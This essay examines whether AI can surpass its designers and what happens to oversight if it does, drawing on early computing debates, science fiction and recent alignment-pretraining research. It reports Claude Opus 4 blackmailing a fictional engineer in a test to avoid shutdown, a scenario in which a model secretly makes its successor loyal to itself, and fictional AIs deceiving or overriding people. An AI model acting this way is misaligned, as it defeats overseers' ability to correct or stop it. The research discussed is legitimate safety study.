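# Can AI systems surpass their designers, and what happens to oversight if they do?

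## The question and its terms

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, tests applicants for one of its engineering teams by having them rewrite a program to run faster on a simulated chip, and it allows them to use AI tools. Hume, the engineer who wrote the test, describes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* how he tried a new model, Claude Opus 4, on it in 2025. The model produced faster code than almost all the human applicants had within the same four-hour limit.

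The case raises two questions: whether a machine can exceed the cognitive abilities of the people who built it, and whether those people can still check, correct and stop it where it does. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the other. Hume had no trouble judging Claude's entry because the simulator counts the clock cycles a program takes, and the lower count wins. A person can compare those counts without being able to write the code. Nobody has a similar measure for a legal strategy or a research plan.

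People were asking both questions when computers were still rare. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who developed much of the basic theory of computing, said that a machine that could think might do so more intelligently than people, "and then where should we be?" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He thought that even if people kept such machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at well-chosen moments, the species would still feel humbled.

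### How current models are made

Most of the systems at issue today are language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of every possible next "token" (a word or word fragment). To write, the program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. It does this calculation with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the output is gibberish at first.

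Engineers begin by training the network on human text, including books, web pages, scientific papers and computer code. At each position in the text, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training software compares these with the token the human author wrote. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that token. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The software then shifts every parameter slightly in whichever direction lowers the penalty, and repeats this across a huge body of text. The network comes to reflect the rules of grammar and the facts of chemistry, which nobody enters by hand, to the extent that doing so makes the next token easier to predict.

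The model produced by this stage is good at continuing text but not especially good at being useful. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. So developers train it further on human ratings. Usually, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Engineers use these choices to fit another network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. They fit it so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means a chance of about 88 per cent. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable.

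Using ratings as a training signal means adjusting the model based on them, so training pushes the model towards answers that raters prefer. Those are the correct answers only to the extent that the raters can tell which answers are correct.

Some tasks need no rater because a program can mark the attempts. A mathematics problem may have a known answer, and software either passes its tests or fails them. Developers have the model attempt such tasks many times, let the program mark the attempts, and raise the probability of the steps that led to success. They can train a model this way even if nobody knows how to solve the problem, as long as someone supplies a reliable way to mark it.

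Some of the field's founders proposed similar schemes. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. He noted that if the teacher has no other channel, the information reaching the pupil cannot exceed the total number of rewards and punishments. A rater's choice between two answers carries at most one bit, while a page of prose carries far more, which helps explain why developers start with text and leave ratings for later. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that a brain-like machine would be trained much like a baby, with demonstration and reinforcement first and talk afterwards.

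Designers therefore choose the text, the size and layout of the network, the instructions to the raters and the tasks to be marked, but they do not write the resulting behaviour line by line. When an ordinary program does something odd, a programmer can in principle find the line responsible, whereas in a trained network the cause is spread over a vast number of parameters, none of which means much alone. Turing expected as much of learning machines, whose teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though he added that the teacher might still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Developers are now in roughly that position, since they test their models at length and can partly trace what happens inside them. According to Good, people would tend to say that a machine had made a "judgement" when its designers did not fully understand the logic of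 its decision.

### What the words mean

A designer is someone who builds or trains a system. A system surpasses a designer if it does better than the designer on a stated task, with stated time and tools. "Smarter than its designers" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the task, the time and the comparison group.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* entry distinguishes the quality of thinking (apt conception, true representation, correct reasoning) from its speed and from its breadth, meaning the variety of things a thinker can conceive and the variety of ways it can go about them. A pocket calculator does long division faster and more accurately than the engineers who designed it, but it can do almost nothing else. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines,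 had this distinction in mind. He wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines that in no way exceed human intelligence may still exceed people in the performance of tasks, through speed and precision.

Whether an AI system outperforms people on a task can depend on the time limit. When Hume wrote, the best human solution to his test without a time limit was still better than anything a Claude model had produced.

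Most of the confusion comes from the comparison group, since "designers" may mean a single engineer, the company's best specialist in some subject, or the whole organisation with its staff, computers and accumulated work. A model could outdo an engineer at the engineer's own speciality and still be far from matching the organisation that built it. Job applicants are another group, and outperforming nearly all of them is impressive but does not by itself show that Claude had outperformed the best engineers the company already employed.

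Much of the evidence on whether AI systems can surpass their designers comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems with each other and sometimes with humans. A score measures performance on those tasks under the test conditions. Any claim that the system would perform similarly on other work needs separate evidence.

Oversight means observing and judging what a system does so that people can correct it. The overseer is whoever does the judging, whether a person, a group or a weaker AI system. Control is the power to change or stop what the system does. Either can easily exist without the other. An auditor who sees a fault but has no authority over the machine has oversight without control. It is also possible to have control without oversight, as when a person can switch off a machine but has no idea what it is doing. Wiener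 compared that person's position to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand, because no signals come back from the muscles to show where the limbs are. Control depends on information from oversight and fails when that information is missing or late.

Alignment is the match between what a system aims at and what its designers or users intend. A system has an aim, in this sense, when its behaviour tends steadily towards some result, whether or not it wants anything. Homing missiles, as Good pointed out, behave as if they were motivated. Wiener argued early on that people who cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it should make sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it."

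Alignment and control can partly substitute for each other. If a system's aims closely match its users' intentions, the lack of an off switch may never matter, and people can correct a badly aligned system if they can see and stop what it does. The serious worry is a system that is both badly aligned and beyond correction. A wide gap in ability between people and the system might cause both problems, because raters who cannot tell good answers from bad ones give a poor training signal and later oversee the system poorly.

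Superintelligence, the extreme case, is a system that greatly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Brundage (2015), reviewing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, describes it similarly, as a system far above human intelligence "in virtually all areas". Hume's result falls far short of this, because a win on one engineering test shows superiority at only one task within one time limit. Even a long list of such wins might not cover everything that matters.

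### A short chronology

- 1843: Ada Lovelace, the English mathematician, publishes notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he planned and never finished, and writes that it "has no pretensions to originate anything".
- 1950: Turing answers her that machines surprise him all the time, and that a machine which learns does not fit the description of one that merely follows orders.
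- 1952: The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asks in the title of a paper whether a mechanical chess player can outplay its designer, and argues that it can.
- 1960: Wiener maintains in the journal *Science* that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that learned from play, replies there that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* preserves.
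- 1965: Good gives the idea of a machine beyond all human ability its classic definition, under the name "ultraintelligent machine".

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He guessed that it would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

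Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person and could design a better machine than itself. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

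The reasoning has a gap because Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, however clever, while computers are the work of large teams. A machine that outclasses each member of a team might still fall short of the team. His 1962 essay suggests a way to close the gap. In it, Good imagines machines that exchange information directly and so act as a single machine, which gives them an advantage over human committees, whose members have to rely on speech. He also sketches a route in which engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, then a baby Newton for a little more money. They would educate the baby Newton, teach it about its own construction and ask it for a larger and more economical design.

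Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978. He was badly wrong about the date, but that does not refute his argument. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none. An editor of the volume raised the more interesting doubt that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. If improving machines is such a problem, machines could surpass their designers without an intelligence explosion.

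Good's condition that the machine be docile has had less attention than the intelligence explosion. According to an article in Gizmodo, people who quote the passage often leave it out. Under this condition, the machine tells its designers how to control it, rather than the designers working this out themselves. They would then be relying on advice from the machine they were trying to control, on a subject it knows more about than they do. They would need either a way to check the advice or a prior reason to trust it.

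Good had already made a proposal about alignment in a 1959 report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Good wrote that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". By 1962 Good wanted a single machine under United Nations control, fearing that several machines would come into conflict. Good's 1965 formula makes control depend on alignment, since only a docile machine would give honest instructions for its own restraint.

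Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and he added that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reprints the full paragraph and includes this remark.

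## Stories of machines that outgrow their makers

By the time Good recommended taking science fiction seriously, writers had been imagining machines that outgrow their makers for about a century. People debating AI have adopted some of these writers' assumptions but seldom state them. The assumptions are easier to see if one reads each story as a thought experiment and asks which of the machine's abilities exceeds its makers', who notices and when, and what happens to control.

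### Fables of literal obedience

Wiener took his warnings from older tales, in which the magical servant need not be cleverer than its master. He says magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) retells Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water for him. The boy has forgotten the words that stop it and nearly drowns before the sorcerer comes home. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father uses a talisman to wish for £200, and the money arrives as a payment from the factory where his son has just died in an accident.

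Wiener expected learning machines to be just as literal. A machine built to win a war game would accept the destruction of its own side unless the programmers had made survival part of the definition of victory. In his 1960 article, he described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output that bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. The harm in these cases comes from a badly specified order and the lack of any way to stop the work in time. A more intelligent broom might have been safer if it had understood and cared about what the boy wanted.

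### From Butler to Chiang

In 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He wrote that people were steadily giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He expected people to lose control by becoming dependent on machines, as more people spent their working lives tending them. He thought the machines would treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, because they would need humans to feed, repair and build them. Butler called for every machine to be destroyed immediately. If readers replied that this was impossible, he said, their answer proved that their servitude had already begun.

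Butler returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). According to Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, he now compared machines to parasites that live on people's preference for material comfort, and he feared that human bodies would degenerate as machines took over their work. The novel's Erewhonians act on this argument and keep control by destroying almost three centuries' worth of inventions. An obvious weakness in Butler's comparison with evolution is that machines multiply only if people find them useful, so buyers do the selecting and could in principle stop. His argument has to be that each purchase makes sense by itself, but that together they leave people unable to give up the machines.

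In Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master" (1899), the inventor Moxon plays chess against an automaton he has built. When he checkmates it, it strangles him while a friend who has come in unnoticed watches. The automaton exceeds its maker only in strength, and Moxon discovers this too late to stop it.

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers called the Machines run the world economy. They plan better than any person, and their calculations have become too complicated for engineers to check. Officials notice small errors, such as a surplus of steel and a canal that is behind schedule. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, works out that the errors are deliberate and that they reduce the influence of people who oppose the Machines. The Machines are following a rule against letting humanity come to harm, and they have calculated that humanity would suffer without them.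 By the time Calvin understands this, people no longer control the economy, and she thinks they are better off.

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government puts a computer in charge of its nuclear weapons and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can tamper with it. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart and demands a connection to it, and the two develop mathematics beyond anything their designers know. Charles Forbin, who led the project, notices early that the machine is exceeding its specifications, but he cannot stop it. When the two governments cut the connection, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. The Americans had given up control before they knew how capable the machine was, because they had built it without an off switch.

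The computer in Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) surpasses people in general reasoning. The American military builds it to plan wars, but it has no interest in them, and a threat to dismantle it doesn't change this. It lectures scientists on the shortcomings of humanity and evolution, then eventually stops communicating. It never tries to rule its builders, but they can no longer use it.

Ted Chiang's "The Evolution of Human Science", which first appeared in the journal *Nature* in 2000 under another title, imagines "metahumans", born to ordinary people who chose a treatment that enhanced their children's minds. Although metahumans are not machines, they pose the same problem. Their science has advanced so far that human researchers spend their careers interpreting its publications and taking its products apart to see how they work. Everyone knows about the gap, and it causes no conflict.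 Humans can no longer contribute original research, and any judgement they make of the metahumans' work depends on accounts simplified for them.

### Five assumptions

The familiar version of the plot combines five assumptions. Writers have managed without each of them.

- **A product can exceed its maker.** In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground, physically weak, while a worldwide Machine meets their bodily needs. Civilisation collapses when the Machine's repair equipment itself falls into disrepair. Nothing in the plot requires the Machine to be cleverer than the engineers who built it, since the gap opens through human decline.
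- **The superiority is general.** Bierce's automaton is stronger than Moxon and worse at chess. In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), which Taylor and Dorin also discuss, machines contribute logic and people contribute creativity, and the two live together peacefully until aliens invade.
- **The makers learn of it late.** Forbin knows almost at once, and Chiang's human scientists have known for a generation. Early knowledge does not restore the lost position in either story.
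- **Control ends where superiority begins.** The apprentice loses control of a broom. In the *Arabian Nights*, on the other hand, a fisherman faces a jinni that has vowed to kill him, and he flatters it into climbing back into its jar. The jinni is far stronger than he is, though evidently not cleverer. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which brought the word "robot" into English, gives the makers a more material hold. The robots have surrounded the factory, but they cannot make more of themselves without a formula that the humans kept in a safe. The humans could bargain with it if one of them had not burned it.
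- **The machine wants something its makers do not.** Asimov's Machines pursue the human welfare they were built to protect. Butler's letter describes machine minds with the contentment of a spirit that "knows no wants". In another Campbell story, "The Machine" (1935), a machine that has looked after a whole people sees that its care has made them helpless and leaves the planet for their good.

The assumptions are also logically separate. Good's intelligence explosion, for instance, requires machines to have superior ability but not any particular aims. Doubting that machines will want power therefore doesn't refute his argument, which doesn't by itself show that people would lose control.

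### Fiction as evidence

The main objection to arguing from fiction is that people mistake vividness for probability. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. They asked another group to estimate the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break, and this group gave a higher figure. The added detail made the scenario easier to imagine but less likely, because a break could also happen without an invasion.

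The same applies to the five assumptions. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. If each had a 50 per cent chance, the figure would be about 3 per cent. The real assumptions are probably not independent, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly a plot becomes less likely as it adds assumptions. They don't show that AI is safe, because a disaster may not require all five assumptions to hold. In "The Monkey's Paw", for example, the father loses his son without the involvement of any superior intelligence.

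Authors also choose plots for reasons unrelated to likelihood. A story in which the engineers notice a fault and switch off the machine is hard to sell. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study portrayals of AI, surveyed about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. For example, they paired the hope for a life of ease with the fear of becoming obsolete, and the hope for dominance over others with the fear of an uprising. In their account, a hope tends to turn into its paired fear when people lose control of the machines. The survey is good evidence of what writers and their audiences worry about, but not of how likely an uprising is.

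A further objection is that writers give machines human motives. Moxon's automaton kills out of anger at losing, though nothing in its construction explains why losing should matter to it. Čapek at least gives his robots' motive a cause. They begin without feelings and turn on people only after a scientist at the factory experiments with giving them pain and irritability.

Defenders of fiction can accept all this and still find it useful. One coherent story is enough to refute a claim that something must happen, and the stories listed above refute several such claims. Stories can also show how institutions might fail. Jones shows how a government might sensibly remove its own off switch because an enemy could use it too. In Asimov's story, each region's officials have local explanations for its errors, and the pattern appears only when someone compares the regions. Any organisation that divides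 the monitoring of an AI system among several teams could miss a pattern in the same way, whether or not Asimov's Machines are plausible. Fiction is therefore a reasonable source of scenarios to check, though it is a poor guide to how likely they are.

### When models learn from the stories

Language models complicate the objection about human motives because they learn from human text, which includes these stories. A model might behave like a fictional AI because its training text describes so many of them. Researchers have begun to test this, mostly in 2026. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) examined how fiction in the training text affected BERT, an older language model, and found a significant effect on how it generates characters. This doesn't show that fiction makes a model more dangerous.

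In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiment on how writing about AI affects models trained on it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens each. One model received ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with text about menacing non-human intelligences such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two more received the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

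The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or secretly to its own values. Some scenarios came from articles, and the synthetic documents covered the same situations. Others came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column gives the results for the article scenarios after the models were trained further as assistants, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

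| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random would score 50, so scores of 45 and 51 both show almost no preference. After assistant training, the model that had read the extra bad examples did better than the ordinary one. But the order of training seems to matter. When Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only at the very end of the first stage, misaligned choices on the article questions rose to 74 per cent, and they were still at 43 per cent after assistant training.

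This experiment is weak evidence about science fiction in particular, because the filter removed technical and journalistic writing about AI along with the novels. The team tested stories separately by adding public-domain fiction rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories helped much less than the short documents about AI conduct. The researchers suggest that this is because most of a story's words go to plot and scenery. They also note that the short documents resembled the test questions, which may explain much of the difference. They trained each version only once, and picking one of two answers is very different from acting in the world.

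Anthropic's researchers took up the subject after Claude Opus 4 and other models of its generation sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer in a test to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model's safety training did not cover such situations, so it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs from its original training text. They write that these expectations "most likely" came from science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a similar test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

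They then trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, none of them about blackmail, and the stories alone reduced misbehaviour. Training on a larger set of documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, with an emphasis on positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues also report that adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

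Success with good stories does not prove that bad stories caused the blackmail. Showing that would require training a comparable model without the science fiction, which Anthropic did not do. Its most efficient remedy used no fiction, only conversations in which the assistant gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. Press coverage was less cautious. The Next Web (2026) wrote that Claude "did what the stories said it would do".

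Removing stories about AI might not be enough, because models may also pick up behaviour from human characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) gave two models further training on short synthetic stories with only human characters. One experiment trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, including 100 in which a helpful person responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The model then gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. Without those 100 stories, the rate with rude users was below 1 per cent.

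Models can even pick up preferences that no character states. Researchers trained another model, Kimi-K2.6, on stories in which a helper gives equally good advice but shows through body language that they seem to like or dislike spreadsheets. Given a choice between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, the model chose the spreadsheet 66 per cent of the time after the stories suggesting a liking and 16 per cent after those suggesting a dislike. The character's resemblance to the assistant also mattered. When helpful and dismissive characters had different verbal quirks, the model adopted the helpful character's quirk in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10 per cent.

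This might help explain why Anthropic's stories worked better than the rewritten novels, in which the AI was often a side character. But the two projects also differed in model size, story style and tests, so nobody can yet say which difference mattered. The stories in *Story Imprinting* were also far more concentrated and repetitive than fiction in an ordinary training set, where any one plot is a tiny part of the text. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) argues that most narratives in ordinary training data are prosocial, in which case the average influence of stories could be good. The evidence indicates that stories can shift a model's behaviour under experimental conditions, but how much of any current system's misbehaviour comes from science fiction remains unknown.

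## The objection that a machine can do only what its designer put in

Stories about machines that outgrow their makers take it for granted that a product can exceed its maker. Many people, including some who built early computers, have thought this impossible. Their objection runs as follows:

1. A machine only follows instructions.
2. Its instructions come from its designer.
3. Nothing in an output exceeds its source.
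4. So a machine cannot exceed its designer.

Most critics of the argument accept that computers follow instructions. They argue either that the designer is not the only source of what a machine does, or that an output can exceed its source.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

After writing that the Analytical Engine originates nothing, Lovelace continued: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Later writers turned this into the claim that a machine can do *only* what people know how to order, and Turing pointed out in a footnote that the word "only" is not hers. In 1949 the British physicist Douglas Hartree gave her a more modest reading, in which the machines of her time did not seem able to think for themselves but later ones might. Turing agreed and added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, meaning that with the right program and enough storage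 and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer can think for itself, Babbage's engine could in principle have done so too.

Some people say that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not come from what they were taught or from following well-known general principles. His reply shows that the objection may count equally against people, but not that machines are original.

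Others say that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, but this is weak by itself, because he blamed his own hasty calculations, and a badly wired lamp can also surprise the person who wired it. His better reply is that the objection wrongly assumes that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, but reading them doesn't tell anyone the best opening move. Working out consequences can produce knowledge that the person who supplied the rules never had. So an output can exceed its source if "source" means what the designer knows. If "source" means everything that follows from the designer's instructions, perhaps no output can exceed it, but that doesn't limit the machine to the designer's abilities.

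Turing put a small program on the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. A short program can evidently behave in ways an observer cannot predict, although Turing, who knew the program, could have worked out each reply by hand.

Turing's learning machine raises a different difficulty for the objection, because not all of its instructions come from the designer. The designer writes the basic rules, which stay fixed, but learning changes lesser, temporary rules that also depend on what has happened to the machine. Turing used this distinction to explain how a machine's rules could change even though they are supposed to settle what it does in every circumstance, and he suggested a parallel with the United States Constitution. He compared the process to evolution,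 with changes to the machine corresponding to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He also recommended a random element, since a systematic search may have to go through an enormous region without solutions before finding one. Turing was describing a plan, and he admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature".

### Ashby's chess player

Ashby took up the question in March 1952 in a talk at one of the Macy conferences, a series of meetings in New York where mathematicians, engineers and psychologists discussed cybernetics. He asked whether a mechanical chess player could "outplay" its designer, and he set aside machines that win simply by searching more moves ahead. His argument went roughly like this:

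- A designer knows only so much chess. A machine that applies the designer's own rules, without searching any deeper, will play no better than the designer.
- A random source can supply variations in play, including some that the designer would never have thought of.
- Most of these are bad, so the machine tries them out in games, keeps those that go with winning and drops the rest.
- Over many games it builds up a way of playing that the designer did not supply and could not have supplied.

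The designer has to know the rules and be able to say who has won, which takes far less skill than winning.

Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked with Wiener during the war, objected that randomness adds no information. He thought the real question was whether the machine gathers statistics about the game faster than its maker does. He was right that random moves carry no information about which moves are good. The machine gets that information from the results of its games. A win, loss or draw provides at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, so a machine that learns only from results needs a great many games. A person could in principle learn the same lessons from the same games, so any advantage the machine has depends, as Bigelow said, on how many games each can go through and remember.

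Ashby argued in a paper on the subject that a machine able to use information from its own experience can eventually show "more design" than its designer put in, according to an editor's introduction in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of his collected writings. Its true designer is then the person who built it together with the environment that sends it information. This argument is compatible with a weaker principle, that an output cannot exceed all its sources combined, but that principle does not limit a machine to what its designer put in.

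The same chapter reprints Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), which extends the argument from chess to problem-solving in general. Producing answers is easy, Ashby wrote, because a long enough random sequence contains them all. If one reads the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as a binary code, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out a given equation of 13 symbols more than 100,000 times a second. Intelligence lies in selecting the right answer, so a machine exceeds its designer if it can do more selecting than the designer did.

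Ashby explained how this might happen by comparing it to a man shovelling coal into a furnace. The stoker's small effort releases the much larger energy of the coal, so one man can keep a whole factory running, although a medieval engineer would have said that no machine can give out more work than a man puts in. Selection can also work in two stages, with a small selection leading to a larger one. If Ashby knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to ring Green, he makes a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, a selection of 15.6 bits.

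A critic could reply that the secretary's extra 14.6 bits came from the directory, which other people compiled. That is true, but Ashby's argument relies on the machine exceeding its designer by drawing on another source. The example therefore supports him only where such a source exists. A machine cannot select the right economic policy unless it can find out from the economy, or a good model of it, which policies work.

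A more practical worry is that the search would take too long. Ashby imagined a problem with 1,000 settings, each with 100 possible values. Trying every combination would take 100¹⁰⁰⁰ trials, which no machine could finish. If the machine can test each setting separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one per second. Ashby thought that many social and economic problems could be broken up at least partly in this way. He considered chess unusually awkward, because moving a piece one square can abruptly change the value of a position.

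### Samuel's checkers program

A few years later Arthur Samuel put learning by results to a practical test at IBM. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program that looks ahead at least three moves, and further when captures are pending. It scores the positions it could reach and picks a move on the assumption that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for it. The score is a weighted sum:

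score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆

Each *f* is a feature of the position, such as how freely one side can move compared with the other, and each *w* is the weight given to that feature. The program adds a separate term for being ahead in pieces.

One version of Samuel's checkers program learned by rote. It stored positions with their scores, and when a later search reached one of them, the stored score in effect extended the search further ahead. With about 53,000 positions in memory, it played openings very well, but Samuel rated it only a better-than-average novice.

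Another version learned the weights. After each move it compared its earlier score for a position with the score it now reached by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, it shifted weight towards the features that had counted in the position's favour. It also dropped features that seemed unimportant and drew replacements from a reserve of 22. One copy of the program, called Alpha, learned in this way while playing against another, Beta, whose weights stayed the same throughout a game. When Alpha won, Beta copied its weights. After Alpha lost three times, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's weights in case Alpha was stuck.

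In its first series of 28 games, the program played the first seven extremely poorly. By games 15 to 21, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end people were calling it a better-than-average player. Its progress was erratic, with at least 20 different features holding the largest weight at one time or another. After 28 games, it still could not win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner.

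Samuel concluded that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. His detailed results support this only indirectly, because they are mostly games between two copies of the program and the verdicts of amateurs. Burck (1964) gives firmer evidence in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a Fortune magazine article which reports that the program by then consistently beat Samuel. The program had surpassed its designer at checkers, but not the best players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls it a milestone that never lived up to the claims made for it and left people with the false impression that checkers was solved.

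The program is only a partial test of Ashby's claim, because Ashby had excluded victory by deeper search. Samuel told Burck that the machine beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, using no techniques unknown to people. By that account, it won largely in the way Ashby had excluded. The improvement over the 28 games, however, came from learning, because the rules for how far to search stayed the same while the weights changed. It is unknown whether the learned weights would have beaten Samuel without the computer's advantage in search.

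### The exchange in *Science*

Wiener wrote in 1960 that machines transcend some of their designers' limitations. His main evidence was checkers programs that learned, which he said could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours. He granted that their list of features was rigid and their endgames clumsy, but people who had played against them found originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy. He wanted to refute the saying that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, because he thought the public took comfort in it, believing it meant that a machine must always remain open to human interference.

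Samuel lost games to his checkers program, but he could still stop it, change its features or give it a different goal. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support Wiener's conclusion that such programs "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them."

Samuel published a reply that September. In the excerpts at Today in Science History, he writes that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He says its apparent intentions are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. Anyone who disagrees, he says, must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and human actions are as mechanical as the machine's.

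Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology held that people are no more and no less determinate than computers, since their genes program them at birth and experience does the rest. If so, Samuel too can produce only what his genes and experience put in, and the objection that a machine can do only what its designer put in cannot show that his program must be inferior to him. Newell and Simon also had an example of machine originality in the Logic Theory Program, which they wrote with J. C. Shaw. Burck describes how it found proofs for theorems in Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. At least one was shorter than the proof in the book.

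Wiener and Samuel were partly addressing different questions. One is where a machine's aims come from, and the other is how well it pursues them. Samuel separates the two more clearly in his 1959 paper than in his reply. In his checkers program, he fixed by hand the term that rewards being ahead in pieces. He explains that if the term's sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the player tries to lose pieces, and learning would only make it better at that. He calls the sign one of the instructions that define the machine's task. He also notes that without this fixed term, the program could have satisfied its learning rule by counting the squares on the board, because that number never changes and every prediction about it would come true.

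Samuel chose the aim of his checkers program, but not the weights that made it play well. By his own account, he left their correct signs and sizes "unknown and unspecified". Samuel was right about where the program's aims came from, and Wiener was right about the quality of its play. Samuel could claim to have put in that quality only by counting the weights as his own because he wrote the procedure that found them. In that sense, a teacher puts in everything a pupil later discovers, yet some pupils still surpass their teachers.

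Samuel also argued to Burck that people will necessarily remain superior to machines, because teaching a machine to be intelligent seems to require "a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding" than the machine is to have. His own work makes this doubtful. He admitted that he had tried and failed to define some of the concepts checkers experts appear to use. He understood how to build a program that learns, which may well be the greater achievement, but a person can be very good at building such programs and still be worse than they are at what they learn to do.

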